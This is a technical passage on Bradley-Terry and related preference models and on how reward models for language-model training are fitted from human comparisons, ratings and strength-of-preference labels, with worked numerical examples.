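Each label records only which of two responses an annotator preferred. The gap between their scores depends on how often annotators chose each response and on the noise distribution the model assumes. If annotators prefer A to B 75% of the time, the logistic function gives a gap of 1.10. With normal noise, the same 75% gives a gap of 0.67, measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two responses' noise terms.

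A score gap therefore measures how consistently people prefer one response, which may differ from how strongly they prefer it. If two responses were identical except for a spelling mistake in one, almost everyone would choose the correct one, so the fitted gap would be large even though few people would care much about the difference. Two responses that take opposite sides on a divisive question might have a gap near zero, even if every annotator felt strongly.

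Comparing the sizes of gaps also requires using scores rather than strengths. The strengths of A and B differ by 4 and those of B and C by 1, whereas the score gaps are 1.10 and 0.69. Multiplying every strength by 10 would multiply the differences between strengths by 10 but leave the score gaps unchanged. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes Bradley and Terry's advice to base any discussion of differences on the logarithms of the strengths.

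### What unlimited comparisons would not reveal

Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is a matter of convention. Newman sets the average score to zero, which makes each item's strength its odds of beating an average item. In the example, the strengths become 2.62, 0.87 and 0.44.

Because the zero point is arbitrary, scores cannot show whether a response is good. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make the same choices even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. She also considers two separate studies of drinks. A researcher might analyse them together if both used ratings on a common scale, but if they used comparisons, they would need at least one drink in common, because otherwise each study's scores are shifted by a different unknown constant.

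The unit of the scores is a convention too, set by the amount of noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit by letting the noise differ between prompts:

p = σ((r_1 − r_2) / q)

Two responses to a prompt have underlying values r_1 and r_2, and the prompt has a noise scale q. Comparisons identify only the ratio (r_1 − r_2) / q. For example, the first response is preferred 73% of the time whether the difference and the noise scale are both 2 or both 1. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model fixes q at 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows by deriving it from a more general model.

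Bradley-Terry scores form an interval scale only if the noise is the same for every comparison. If annotators are less certain about medical questions than about recipes, equal differences in quality will produce smaller score gaps for the medical responses, and researchers cannot determine why from the choices alone.

### When the scores run off to infinity

Some data have no best-fitting scores. Suppose A beats B in the only comparison between them. A score gap of 1 in A's favor gives this result a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. A larger gap always makes the result more probable, so no finite gap fits best.

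The general condition, which Hunter takes from a 1957 paper by Lester Ford, is that however we divide the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if we draw a comparison graph with items as nodes and an arrow from winner to loser for each comparison annotators made, there must be a path along the arrows from every item to every other. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning strength of preference, calls such a graph strongly connected and notes that the scores are then identifiable up to an additive constant.

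Small datasets often fail this test. In the previous section, the severe and lenient annotators chose A over B and B over C. Those choices have no finite fit because A never loses. Hunter had to leave out 4 of the 87 drivers in a season of American car races because they had come last in every race they entered.

Instead of dropping items, a researcher can add a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before seeing the data. Newman's preferred prior has the same effect as giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average item. With this prior, the choices A over B and B over C give A, B and C strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5. The annotators' choices still determine the order, but the distances depend heavily on the imaginary comparisons. Their influence fades as real comparisons accumulate.

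### Ties

Annotators who can't decide which of two responses is better may declare a tie, which the basic formula doesn't allow for. The simplest fix is to count a tie as half a win for each response. Two extensions of the model instead assign ties their own probability.

In the Rao-Kupper model, an annotator forms a noisy estimate of the score gap and declares a tie if it is too small. The size of this "too close to call" zone depends on a threshold θ, which is greater than 1:

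P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j)

The probability that j beats i has the same form with the items swapped, and whatever remains is the probability of a tie. The Davidson model sets the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie in the ratio

π_i : π_j : ν√(π_i π_j)

where ν controls how common ties are. In both models ties are most likely between equal items. The table uses θ = 2 and ν = 1, which make a third of comparisons between equal items end in a tie.

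| Strengths | Model | First item wins | Tie | Second item wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Either | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 and 1 | Rao-Kupper | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| 3 and 1 | Davidson | 52% | 30% | 17% |

The difference matters to a developer who plans to discard ties. Under the Davidson model, the remaining wins are still split 3 to 1, so the basic model would recover the correct gap. Under the Rao-Kupper model, they are split 4.2 to 1, so the basic model would overestimate the gap. Counting each tie as half a win for each side underestimates the gap in both cases, giving odds of 2.1 to 1 under Davidson and 2.7 to 1 under Rao-Kupper.

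With fewer ties, the method of handling them may make little difference. Cattelan analysed the choices of 303 students in Vienna among six universities for a semester abroad. For each pair of universities, between 6% and 22% of the answers expressed no preference. She used models with normal noise and set Stockholm's score to 0. Counting ties as half-wins gave London a score of 0.98, and a threshold model like Rao and Kupper's gave it 1.00.

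### Rankings of several items

Annotators sometimes rank four or more responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices that each follow Luce's axiom. The annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With strengths of 6, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability

6/9 × 2/3 = 4/9

Hunter proves that this model gives the same probabilities as Bradley-Terry for every pair. For example, three of the six possible rankings of A, B and C place A above B. Their probabilities are 16/36 for A, B, C; 8/36 for A, C, B; and 3/36 for C, A, B, which add up to 27/36, or 75%. Rankings of different lengths can therefore help estimate the same set of scores.

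Hunter fitted the model to the remaining 83 drivers in the 36 car races. One driver, who entered a single race and came fourth, received a score of 4.15. Another averaged about twelfth place over all 36 races and received 2.08. The first driver's score had a standard error of 1.57, so the apparent lead could easily be luck. Ranking items by their fitted scores can be misleading when some items have very little data.

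### Elo

Chess players know the Bradley-Terry model through the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for American chess around 1960. Glickman traces the system's basis to the model in Zermelo's paper, although Elo may not have known of the paper. The now common form of the system multiplies Bradley-Terry scores by about 174, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On this scale, response A in the example leads B by 191 points, and B leads C by 120.

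Elo's method updates the scores after each game instead of fitting all the results together:

new score = old score + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much the scores change after each comparison. The model gives A a 75% chance of beating B, so if K is 32, A gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a loss. When the scores are right, the gains and losses balance on average, so the scores don't tend to drift.

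This procedure takes little computation and lets scores track changes in players' skill, but the same games in a different order can produce different scores. A written response doesn't get better or worse between comparisons, so for a fixed set of responses there is little reason to give recent results more weight. Fitting all the comparisons at once therefore uses the data better.

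## Training a reward model on comparisons

A table of fitted scores covers only the responses that annotators have compared. A policy in training keeps generating new responses, and each one needs a score. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network that calculates a score from the response's text. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores still gives the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other.

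### A language model that outputs one number

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token, its final layers produce a long list of numbers that summarises the text so far. An ordinary language model uses the list to predict the next token. In the standard design that Lambert describes, a reward model processes the prompt followed by the response, takes the list at the last token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

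r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is the list of numbers, or features, for prompt x and response y, and η is the list of weights. Liu and colleagues report that the length of φ is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3.

Training minimises the average of a quantity called the loss. For one comparison, the loss is

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

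This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. Minimising it over the dataset is therefore the maximum likelihood method from the previous section.

The gradient gives the direction in which each adjustable number in the network should move. If p = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, then

∇L = −(1 − p) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

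Each gradient descent step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. Both pushes are proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice, so comparisons that the model already predicts correctly and confidently have little effect.

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
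| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Suppose 75 out of 100 annotators choose the same response, and the model predicts that choice with probability p. Each of the 75 choices pushes the gap between the two responses' scores up by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each of the other 25 pushes it down by an amount proportional to p. These pushes balance when p is 0.75, so training settles at a gap of 1.10, as it would if the scores were stored in a table.

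Liu and colleagues point out that if the features stay fixed and only the weights change, training the reward model is a logistic regression on feature differences. Each row of data holds the first response's features minus the second's, instead of the +1 and −1 that marked the two items in the previous section. Suppose the features are the number of factual errors, with a weight of −1.5, and whether the response uses numbered steps, with a weight of 0.4. A response with steps and no errors scores 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 higher than a response with one error and no steps, so the model predicts that 87% of annotators prefer it. In practice developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the weights.

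### Learning from pairs that annotators judge once

In most preference data, each pair of responses has only one judgment. The comparison graph therefore consists of thousands of separate pairs, each joined by a single arrow, so fitting a separate score to each response would have no finite solution for any pair. As *ResponseRank* notes, developers instead estimate the parameters of one function that scores all responses.

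Suppose that annotators judge 1,000 pairs of responses once each, and that the two responses in each pair are identical except that one uses numbered steps. If annotators choose the response with steps 750 times, the best weight for steps is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. Although each pair is judged only once, all the pairs differ in the same feature, so together they provide the frequency that the Bradley-Terry model needs. The model can then score a response to a new prompt, provided that the response's features affect preferences in much the same way for that prompt.

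The same pooling can mislead a reward model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that if many of the preferred responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may give these features more weight on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. For example, someone who asks for a one-word answer does not want detail. A network with rich enough features can learn such exceptions, but only if the data contain enough of them.

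*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, tested whether a reward model's predictions carry over to new annotators. The researchers divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for the annotators they had learned from. The drop is small, and the annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But the same company had recruited all of them for the same task, so the result may not hold for a very different population.

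Reward models can have more trouble with new kinds of text than with new annotators. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models at Anthropic and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both dataset size and model size. They also tested the models on pairs of responses written by people. In one pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response admits to not knowing, and the worse one gives a fluent explanation with subtle errors. The reward models strongly preferred the worse response, perhaps because they had been trained only on text written by language models.

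### Why score gaps can grow without limit

Suppose a network can fit every label, so that each chosen response in the training data scores higher than the rejected one. Doubling all the scores would double every gap and reduce the loss on every comparison, and doubling them again would reduce it further. No finite set of scores minimizes the loss, just as no finite gap fits best when A beats B in their only comparison.

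A large network can come close to fitting every label when each pair is labelled only once, because no second label contradicts the first. A big enough network could memorise labels that annotators had chosen by tossing a coin. It would then assign very different rewards to the two items in each pair, although the true log-odds were all zero.

Three factors limit the gaps in practice. First, the push on each score shrinks as the gap widens, from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. If training adjusted a single gap directly, the gap would grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would add about 2.3. Second, similar pairs with opposite verdicts limit the gaps as long as the network cannot tell the pairs apart. Third, developers usually stop training early. Lambert reports that they most often make one pass through the data to avoid overfitting,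 which is when a model learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. During a single pass, each label is new to the network, so the network cannot have memorised it yet.

Christiano and colleagues, who trained simulated robots from comparisons of short clips, made more than one pass over the comparisons. To limit overfitting, they penalized the squares of the network's weights and adjusted the penalty's strength until the loss on held-out data was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. In some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

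These restraints keep the gaps finite, but they don't guarantee that a gap equals the log-odds of people's choices. Bai and colleagues tested this by comparing predictions with held-out judgements. A model trained only on judgements of helpfulness was very well calibrated, meaning that annotators agreed with it at about the rate its gaps implied. A model trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The researchers expected good calibration only for responses like those in the training data, and found that calibration became unreliable as policies reached much higher scores.

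### Choices in the first systems

Early systems all used the basic loss but changed it in ways that still shape the field. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random. The probability of choosing the first clip becomes

P = 0.9 · σ(gap) + 0.05

which can never exceed 95%. They reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is, whereas under the plain formula the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair with a gap of 6, the plain loss is 6.0 and the push on each score is almost 1. With the extra term, the loss is 3.0 and the push is 0.04, so one slip does little damage.

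The extra term also changes how a gap relates to the share of annotators who choose each clip. If 90% choose the first clip, the best-fitting gap is 2.20 in the plain model and 2.83 with the extra term, which accounts for some of the dissent as random answers. If more than 95% choose the first clip, no finite gap fits best with the extra term.

The researchers then rescaled the rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, because comparisons do not determine their zero point. Fixing the standard deviation sets their scale, which affects how strongly the rewards influence a policy when developers weigh them against a penalty.

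For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data because it trained on the same responses repeatedly. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. The model then processes each response only once, which also saves a lot of computation, and the averaging gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as a prompt with four.

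"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" shifted all the reward model's scores by the same amount before reinforcement learning, so that the average score of responses written by its annotators was zero.

Bai and colleagues showed annotators two responses at a time and recorded how strong each preference was. They dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong. To relate their reward model's scores to results from human testers, they converted the scores into Elo points at the usual rate of about 174 (400/ln 10) points per unit of score.

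The reward model for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, also from 2022, could learn from comparisons in which every response was poor. Annotators chose among several responses but could mark them all as bad. The developers then treated the comparison as if a "phantom" option with a fixed score of 0 had won. If two bad responses each score 1, the phantom's predicted probability of winning is 1/(1 + 2e), or 16%, and the loss is 1.86. If each scores −2, the probability is 79% and the loss is 0.24. Training therefore pushes both scores below zero, which a choice between the two responses could not do. A further penalty kept scores centred on zero, so the phantom stood for a response of about average quality. The developers also added a random response from another conversation to each comparison, to teach the model to score off-topic answers low.

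### A free constant for every prompt

Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the freedom is much greater, because each prompt can have its own constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any function of the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so c(x) cancels from the gap, and r and r′ have exactly the same loss. In the linear example, a feature such as "the prompt is about biology" has the same value for both responses. The difference is zero, and the data say nothing about its weight.

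The table gives two sets of invented scores for the photosynthesis and South African president examples from the first section.

| Prompt and response | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis, numbered stages | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Photosynthesis, paragraphs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| President, correct name | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| President, wrong name | 0.0 | −4.0 |

Both sets of scores predict that 62% of annotators prefer the numbered stages and 95% prefer the correct president. The correct president scores highest of all four responses in the first set, but below both photosynthesis responses in the second. Comparing responses to the same prompt could not show which set is right, no matter how many comparisons were made.

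Training still produces some constant for each prompt, which depends on the network's starting point and on what it has learned from other prompts. If factual errors lower scores on thousands of prompts, a response full of errors will probably get a low score on a new prompt too. The constants may therefore contain information about quality, even though the loss does not require it.

### Why the policy doesn't need the constant

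The missing zero matters less than it might seem, because the main use of a reward model is to train a policy, and the best policy doesn't depend on the constants. Recall that training maximises the average score minus τ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref. For a given prompt, Liu and colleagues give the best possible policy as

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

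The policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) to every score multiplies each product, and therefore Z(x), by exp(c(x)/τ), so this factor cancels in the division.

The unit doesn't cancel. For any two responses, the formula gives

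new odds = original odds × exp(score gap / τ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, and A's score is 1 higher. When τ is 1, the best policy writes A 73% of the time, which is also the share of annotators who prefer A. When τ is 0.5, it writes A 88% of the time. Doubling all scores has the same effect as halving τ, so either change would then raise the policy's rate of writing A to 98%. A reward model whose score gaps have grown through overfitting therefore weakens the penalty, even if it ranks every response as before.

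Real training only approximates the perfect optimisation that the formula describes. As Lambert explains, a training step makes a response more probable if the number attached to the response is positive and less probable if that number is negative. If the number were the raw score, a large constant added to every score would make all sampled responses to a prompt more probable, good or bad, and add noise. Algorithms therefore usually measure each score against an average. Group Relative Policy Optimization, for instance, samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their average score, which removes the constant. Its original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the unit of the scores does not affect the updates either.

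Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same link between scores and choices but skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(x, y) = τ · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + τ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' rewards. Developers can put the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on comparisons.

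### Uses that need a common zero

Reward scores can be used to choose the best of several responses to one prompt, or to compare two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model, because each prompt's constant cancels. Average scores on different sets of prompts are not directly comparable. If a policy's responses average 1.2 on coding prompts and 0.4 on medical ones, the policy may be better at coding, or the coding prompts may have higher constants. Similarly, a chatbot's average score may change from week to week only because users are asking different questions.

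A fixed quality threshold is unsafe too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six released reward models on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset with human ratings from 0 to 4. For each model, they found the score threshold that kept the top 30% of responses in one half of the data. The same threshold kept between 26% and 35% of the other half. On the later dataset HelpSteer2, it kept between 46% and 60% for five of the six models. Some of this increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, which came from different sources, but a developer can't tell whether it does from the threshold alone.

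A single score is not the probability that a response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) advises developers who want to use scores to block unsafe responses to add a calibration step that turns the scores into probabilities. This step requires some outside labels of which responses are safe.

The constant can also matter when developers combine scores with another measure. To choose among responses to a message, Sparrow's developers converted each score into the predicted probability of beating an average response, then multiplied that probability by a measure of how well the response followed the chatbot's rules. If a prompt's constant is high, all the probabilities are close to 1 and the rules largely decide the winner, whereas a low constant gives differences in preference more weight. Adding the unconverted score to the rule measure would avoid this problem, because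 the constant would change the total for every response to the prompt by the same amount.

### Centring and anchoring

One way to supply the missing zero is centring, which means subtracting an average from the scores. Christiano, Ouyang and their colleagues set one zero for the whole reward model, which left the differences between prompts unchanged. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried centring each prompt separately. They had two language models write twelve reference responses per prompt, then subtracted the average score of those references from the score of every response to that prompt.

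Centring made the selection of the best responses across the dataset worse for all six models, whereas it should have helped if the constants were only noise. The top 30% by raw score had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection, and centring lowered these averages by 0.07 to 0.33. Three of the six models had learned from comparisons alone, so their raw scores contained useful information that their training had not required them to learn.

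This doesn't make the constants trustworthy. In HelpSteer2, human ratings showed almost no tendency for some prompts to have better responses than others, yet differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Raw scores may help when response quality really differs between prompts, but they may mislead when it doesn't.

Another approach is anchoring, which adds evidence about how good responses are in absolute terms. Sparrow's phantom option is an early example. Ratings can also provide this evidence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training otherwise identical reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. With the term, the larger of two models picked responses rated 0.12 points higher across prompts, but its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% instead of 76.1%.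 A developer who measured only accuracy within prompts would have picked the model that was worse at choosing across prompts.

Ratings from people are expensive, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) takes its anchors from two AI judges and an existing reward model. Each AI judge grades a response on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and a weighted sum gives the overall grade. The existing reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, is a less convincing anchor because it was trained on comparisons, so its scores have free constants too.

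### Current practice

In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still presents the plain Bradley-Terry loss as the standard way to train a reward model. Developers have published many variants, but none has become the accepted best practice. Even when annotators record how strong their preferences are, developers most often keep only the record of which response won. Meta used strength of preference for its Llama 2 models and dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

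Of the 16 reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined, ten were trained only on comparisons and two on a mixture of comparisons and ratings. However, seven of the ten belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, so these counts are weak evidence of what developers generally do.

Centring remains optional. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the usual remedies for the weaknesses of Bradley-Terry reward models. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. Performance fell as the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.1, so the researchers left the penalty out.

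## The case for keeping ratings and strength of preference

Developers who keep only the winner of each comparison lose information that annotators could easily give them. A narrow win gets the same label as a clear one, and a choice between two bad responses gets the same label as a choice between two good ones. Ties don't fit the basic comparison loss, so developers often drop them.

### Why the size of a win matters

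*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has better style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far more valuable. If the medical correction had been worth only 0.1 units, annotators would have made the same three choices, but B would have been the better model. Because the same choices can fit both cases, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the best available model.

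The theorem treats the preference between two responses as fixed. In practice, people's choices vary, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this variation to estimate the gap in reward between the responses. But the gap reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, so correcting a spelling mistake could produce as large a gap as correcting a medical error.

Strength of preference matters most when improving the answer to one prompt worsens the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked its loss on 100 held-out examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore made trade-offs between prompts without any data on which prompts mattered more.

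To get such data, the researchers asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other, and collected over 25,000 answers. Annotators said this took about 6–10% longer than just choosing between the responses. They valued replacing a response that consisted only of an error code highly, and replacing an adequate explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one very little. Models trained on these amounts did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts.

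Unlike verbal grades, money has a natural unit, so $5 is five times $1. This helps only if an extra dollar means the same to an annotator at every amount. The amounts are weak evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Whitfill and Slocum present them as evidence against it because the distribution of amounts has thinner tails than a logistic curve, but the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgements of the same pair, which implies little about how amounts are distributed across thousands of different pairs.

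### Predicting ratings directly

The simplest way to use ratings is to train the reward model to predict them. If t is a response's rating, the regression loss is

L = (r(x, y) − t)²

If three annotators rate a response 3, 4 and 5, the best score for the reward model to give it is their average, 4. Because scores have to match ratings, the model can no longer add an arbitrary constant to all the scores for a prompt. Two responses to the same prompt therefore both get low scores if they are bad and high scores if they are good.

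Scores from models trained on ratings are easier to interpret than scores from models trained on comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained regression models whose scores usually fell between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best comparison-trained model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a benchmark, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. They recommend regression models for filtering training data, where developers may want a fixed quality threshold.

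Regression makes the strongest assumptions about what a rating means. Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, so ratings must form an interval scale. A 4 must also mean the same thing from every annotator and on every prompt. Differences in how harshly annotators rate affect the training data unless developers correct for them or average over enough annotators.

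### Margins and weights

Other methods keep the comparison loss and adjust it for the strength of each preference. Meta's Llama 2 developers subtracted a margin m from the score gap:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

One version of the loss used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades of preference, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, training pushes the two scores apart as hard when the preferred response already scores 3 higher as the plain loss does when the scores are equal.

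Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

L = −m · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This scaled loss has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. The table shows the loss for three cases.

| Annotator's grade | Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
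| Slightly better (m = 1) | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Much better (m = 3) | 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Much better (m = 3) | −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss assumes that each grade corresponds to a gap of roughly fixed size. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 means that 95% of annotators would agree, so using a margin of 3 for "much better" assumes near-unanimity. The scaled loss assumes that the grade determines how many votes a judgement should count for. Suppose one annotator finds A much better and two find B slightly better. If "much better" counts as three votes and "slightly better" as one, the best-fitting gap favours A by 0.41, even though most annotators chose B.

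Some developers use margins without asking annotators for grades. Fang, Lin and colleagues (*ChARM*, 2025) trained a reward model for role-playing chatbots and calculated the margin from how much more easily the model itself could predict the chosen response than the rejected one. This margin measures the model's confidence and contains no new human judgement.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that margins and weights don't come from any model of how people choose grades, so developers must set them by hand. A calculation supports the objection. With a reward gap of 1 and a margin of 3, the margin formula gives the first response a 12% chance of winning and the second a 2% chance. These can't be the probabilities of the only two outcomes, because they add up to 14% instead of 100%.

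### Grades as shares of the population

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, turn each grade into a probability. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. A tie becomes 50%. If Z is the probability for the first response, the loss is

L = −Z · log σ(r_1 − r_2) − (1 − Z) · log σ(r_2 − r_1)

When Z is 0.75, this loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10 between the two scores, so labels between 0 and 1 help keep gaps from growing without limit. Ties also become useful, because they pull two scores together.

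The method assumes that annotators' labels are right on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response and annotators can only choose a win or a tie. Counting a tie as half a win, the assumption holds if 60% of annotators declare a win and 40% a tie, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu, Pan and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But guesses about other people's preferences could easily share an error, for instance, if annotators overestimate how many people agree with them.

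This definition also changes what "slightly better" means. Under NVIDIA's instructions, annotators use it for minor differences, so a response that wins only because the other has a spelling mistake would be "slightly better". Liu, Pan and colleagues would grade the same preference close to 100%, because their grades measure agreement. Their grades would therefore not solve the problem of the medical error and the style improvement.

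If the assumption holds, finer labels contain less random noise than plain choices, and the researchers prove that this reduces the risk of overfitting. They tested the idea on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. A small Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy with plain choices, 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. On held-out data similar to the training data, the gain from five grades was under half a point. The researchers generated the labels from another reward model's scores, not from people's judgments, and did so in a way that made their assumption true. The experiment therefore shows how useful ideal grades could be.

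Results for ties were less consistent. Replacing a quarter of the comparisons with ties, while keeping the total number the same, raised the Llama model's accuracy on familiar data from 92.2% to 93.4% but left its RewardBench accuracy at about 77%. Training on ties alone failed, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

### Learning the boundaries between grades

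Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between grades instead of using fixed numbers. In their model, the annotator perceives the score gap plus logistic noise and reports the grade whose interval contains the result. Suppose there are four grades with boundaries at −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and the true gap is 1. The table gives the probability of each grade.

| Annotator's grade | Perceived gap | Probability |
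|---|---|---|
| Response 1 better | Above 1.5 | 38% |
| Response 1 slightly better | 0 to 1.5 | 35% |
| Response 2 slightly better | −1.5 to 0 | 19% |
| Response 2 better | Below −1.5 | 8% |

The first two probabilities add up to 73%, the usual Bradley-Terry prediction for a score gap of 1, so the grades add detail without changing the model of which response wins. With three grades, including a tie, this is the Rao-Kupper model. Liu, Pan and colleagues had rejected that model for reward training, partly because developers would have to tune more parameters as the number of grades grew. Here, training sets the boundaries between grades along with the scores, so developers don't have to tune them.

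The method assumes only that grades are in order and that all annotators share the same boundaries. On several benchmarks, it matched or beat methods that use margins, weights or fixed probabilities. On new data, its predicted grade was within one step of the annotator's about 85% of the time. This is a lenient test, because predicting "slightly better" counts as a success when the annotator chose "better". The method also doesn't stop scores from growing without limit. If a network places every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying the scores and boundaries by the same factor can keep improving the fit, so the researchers add a penalty.

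### Strength without extra questions

Annotators may reveal how strong a preference is without being asked, for example by answering quickly. But some people read faster than others, so response times aren't directly comparable between annotators. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups, such as the judgements of one annotator, and uses only their order.

Suppose an annotator judges one pair in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. The method ranks the first pair's score gap above the second's and places a fixed value of 0 below both, because the chosen response should have the higher score in each pair. It then fits this order with the Plackett-Luce model, treating score gaps as the items in the ranking. If the gaps are 1.7 and 0.5, the probability of the observed order is

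e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42

With only one pair in a group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

In simulations, the method matched the plain model's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. With real judgements from 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset, response times didn't improve accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, possibly because annotators had also spent time answering other questions about each pair. Using grades of "slightly" or "clearly" better improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points.

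The most useful signal was therefore agreement between annotators, which requires no grades and comes from asking several people for a plain choice, as the Bradley-Terry model would suggest. This supports keeping information about strength of preference, but it also suggests that a developer might gain more from extra annotators than from extra grades.

### A probability for every grade

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with probabilities for the grades 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities the language model assigns to the nine digits as the next word. Suppose response A has a 50% chance of an 8 and a 50% chance of a 7, while B has a 40% chance of a 7 and a 60% chance of a 6. A wins if it gets an 8, or if it gets a 7 and B gets a 6, so its chance of winning is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. Training raises this probability for chosen responses.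 To use the model, developers average the grades, weighted by probability, which gives A a score of 7.5.

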